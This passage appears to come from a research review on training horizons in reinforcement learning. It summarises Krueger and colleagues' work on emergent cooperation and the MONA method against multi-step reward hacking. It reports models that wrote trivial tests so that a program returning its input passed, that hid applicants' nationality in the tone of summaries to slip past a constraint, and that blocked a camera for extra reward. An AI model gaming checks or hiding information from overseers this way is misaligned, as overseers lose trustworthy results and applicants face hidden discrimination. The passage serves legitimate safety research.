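With plain REINFORCE, they did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The agents then often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A learner that cooperates gets higher rewards over several steps, so it is more likely to be copied, even though its own updates don't account for future rewards. Agents also cooperated when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, and so is getting a higher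 reward now.

Q-learning sometimes led to cooperation without selection between learners. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. Its estimates for the two actions stayed almost equal, at about −0.07. When defecting looked better, the agent defected several times in a row, which earned −1/2 a step and lowered its estimate for defecting again. The effect persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. However, Krueger and colleagues had started the agent with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

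They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. With this change, Q-learning agents no longer cooperated most of the time. It also reduced cooperation under population-based training to near the level of plain REINFORCE, except in some small populations with frequent replacement, where cooperation was still as high as 20%. But it didn't help in a simulated news service, where population-based training had led to recommendations that changed users' interests more.

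None of this required the agents to plan. In the REINFORCE experiments, the whole policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. The results show that γ = 0 limits only the updates that use it. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best long-run results also selects for long-term behaviour, whatever γ each model was trained with.

### Short-term training with long-term approval

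Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use short-term training as a safety measure. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that its designers would not want, when it takes several steps. An agent might, for instance, disable a sensor first and exploit the gap later. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. If r(s, a) is the immediate reward and A(s, a) is the overseer's approval, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

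r(s, a) + A(s, a).

This is the same as training with γ = 0 on a modified reward. The agent no longer gains from disabling the sensor unless the overseer approves of it.

An agent trained with this method can still act with foresight, which comes from the overseer's approval rather than from the agent's later rewards. If the approval equalled 0.99 times the expected optimal value of the next state, an agent trained with γ = 0 would act just like an optimal agent with γ = 0.99. If the approval instead reflects the values of an expert's policy, the method amounts to one round of policy iteration, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's.

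They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The prompt told the model to program badly, so that training had something to improve. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Across ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

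In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.4. With ordinary training, the model exceeded that by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing applicants of some nationalities more negatively than others. With MONA, the average stayed near 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not change the model's decisions.

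Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world to try longer horizons. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the episode. It could get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. They varied M, the number of steps over which the agent's plan counted rewards, from 1 to 50. Unlike a discount factor, M is a strict cutoff. With accurate approval, the agent did the task properly at M = 1, and blocking the camera became more common as M grew. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a larger M to do the task well. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent started doing it only at larger values of M.

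But a longer horizon isn't always better or more dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A short-sighted agent can also carry out the first part of a reward hack without planning the rest, because that part is rewarded on its own. It may then need only a few steps of foresight to exploit the hack.

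The protection also depends on how the overseer decides. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. The method also doesn't stop single-step hacks, such as a program that contains the expected answers, and it rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and present it as preparation for more capable ones.

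### Does a longer training horizon lead to longer plans?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly. In the grid world, the agent calculated the best plan for each M, so M affected its behaviour by design. The language-model experiments show that removing the reward for a two-step strategy can prevent a model from learning it, but they don't show how far ahead the model plans in other tasks.

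Indirect evidence suggests that a low γ can make agents perform worse on long tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it ran. At γ = 0.99, they did worse as episodes grew longer than the effective horizon of 100 steps. The paper conjectures that the agents were almost ignoring rewards beyond that point, but larger problems may also be harder for other reasons. When Ma and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter language model with the lower γ, it also took fewer turns on hard tasks and failed more of them. But taking more turns doesn't show that an agent is planning further ahead, because it can complete a long task by choosing one sensible step at a time.

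A high γ doesn't guarantee long-range planning. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) studies agents that receive a goal as part of their input. As the horizon grows, an agent's actions carry less information about its goal, so a policy trained on those actions can learn to respond to irrelevant features of the state and neglect the goal.

A direct test would be to train copies of the same model with different values of γ and then give them unfamiliar tasks in which a sacrifice now brings a benefit after a varying delay. If γ sets the planning horizon, the copies trained with a higher γ should still make the sacrifice at longer delays. The questionnaires on language models' time preferences can't test this, because they compare finished models and don't vary the γ used in training.
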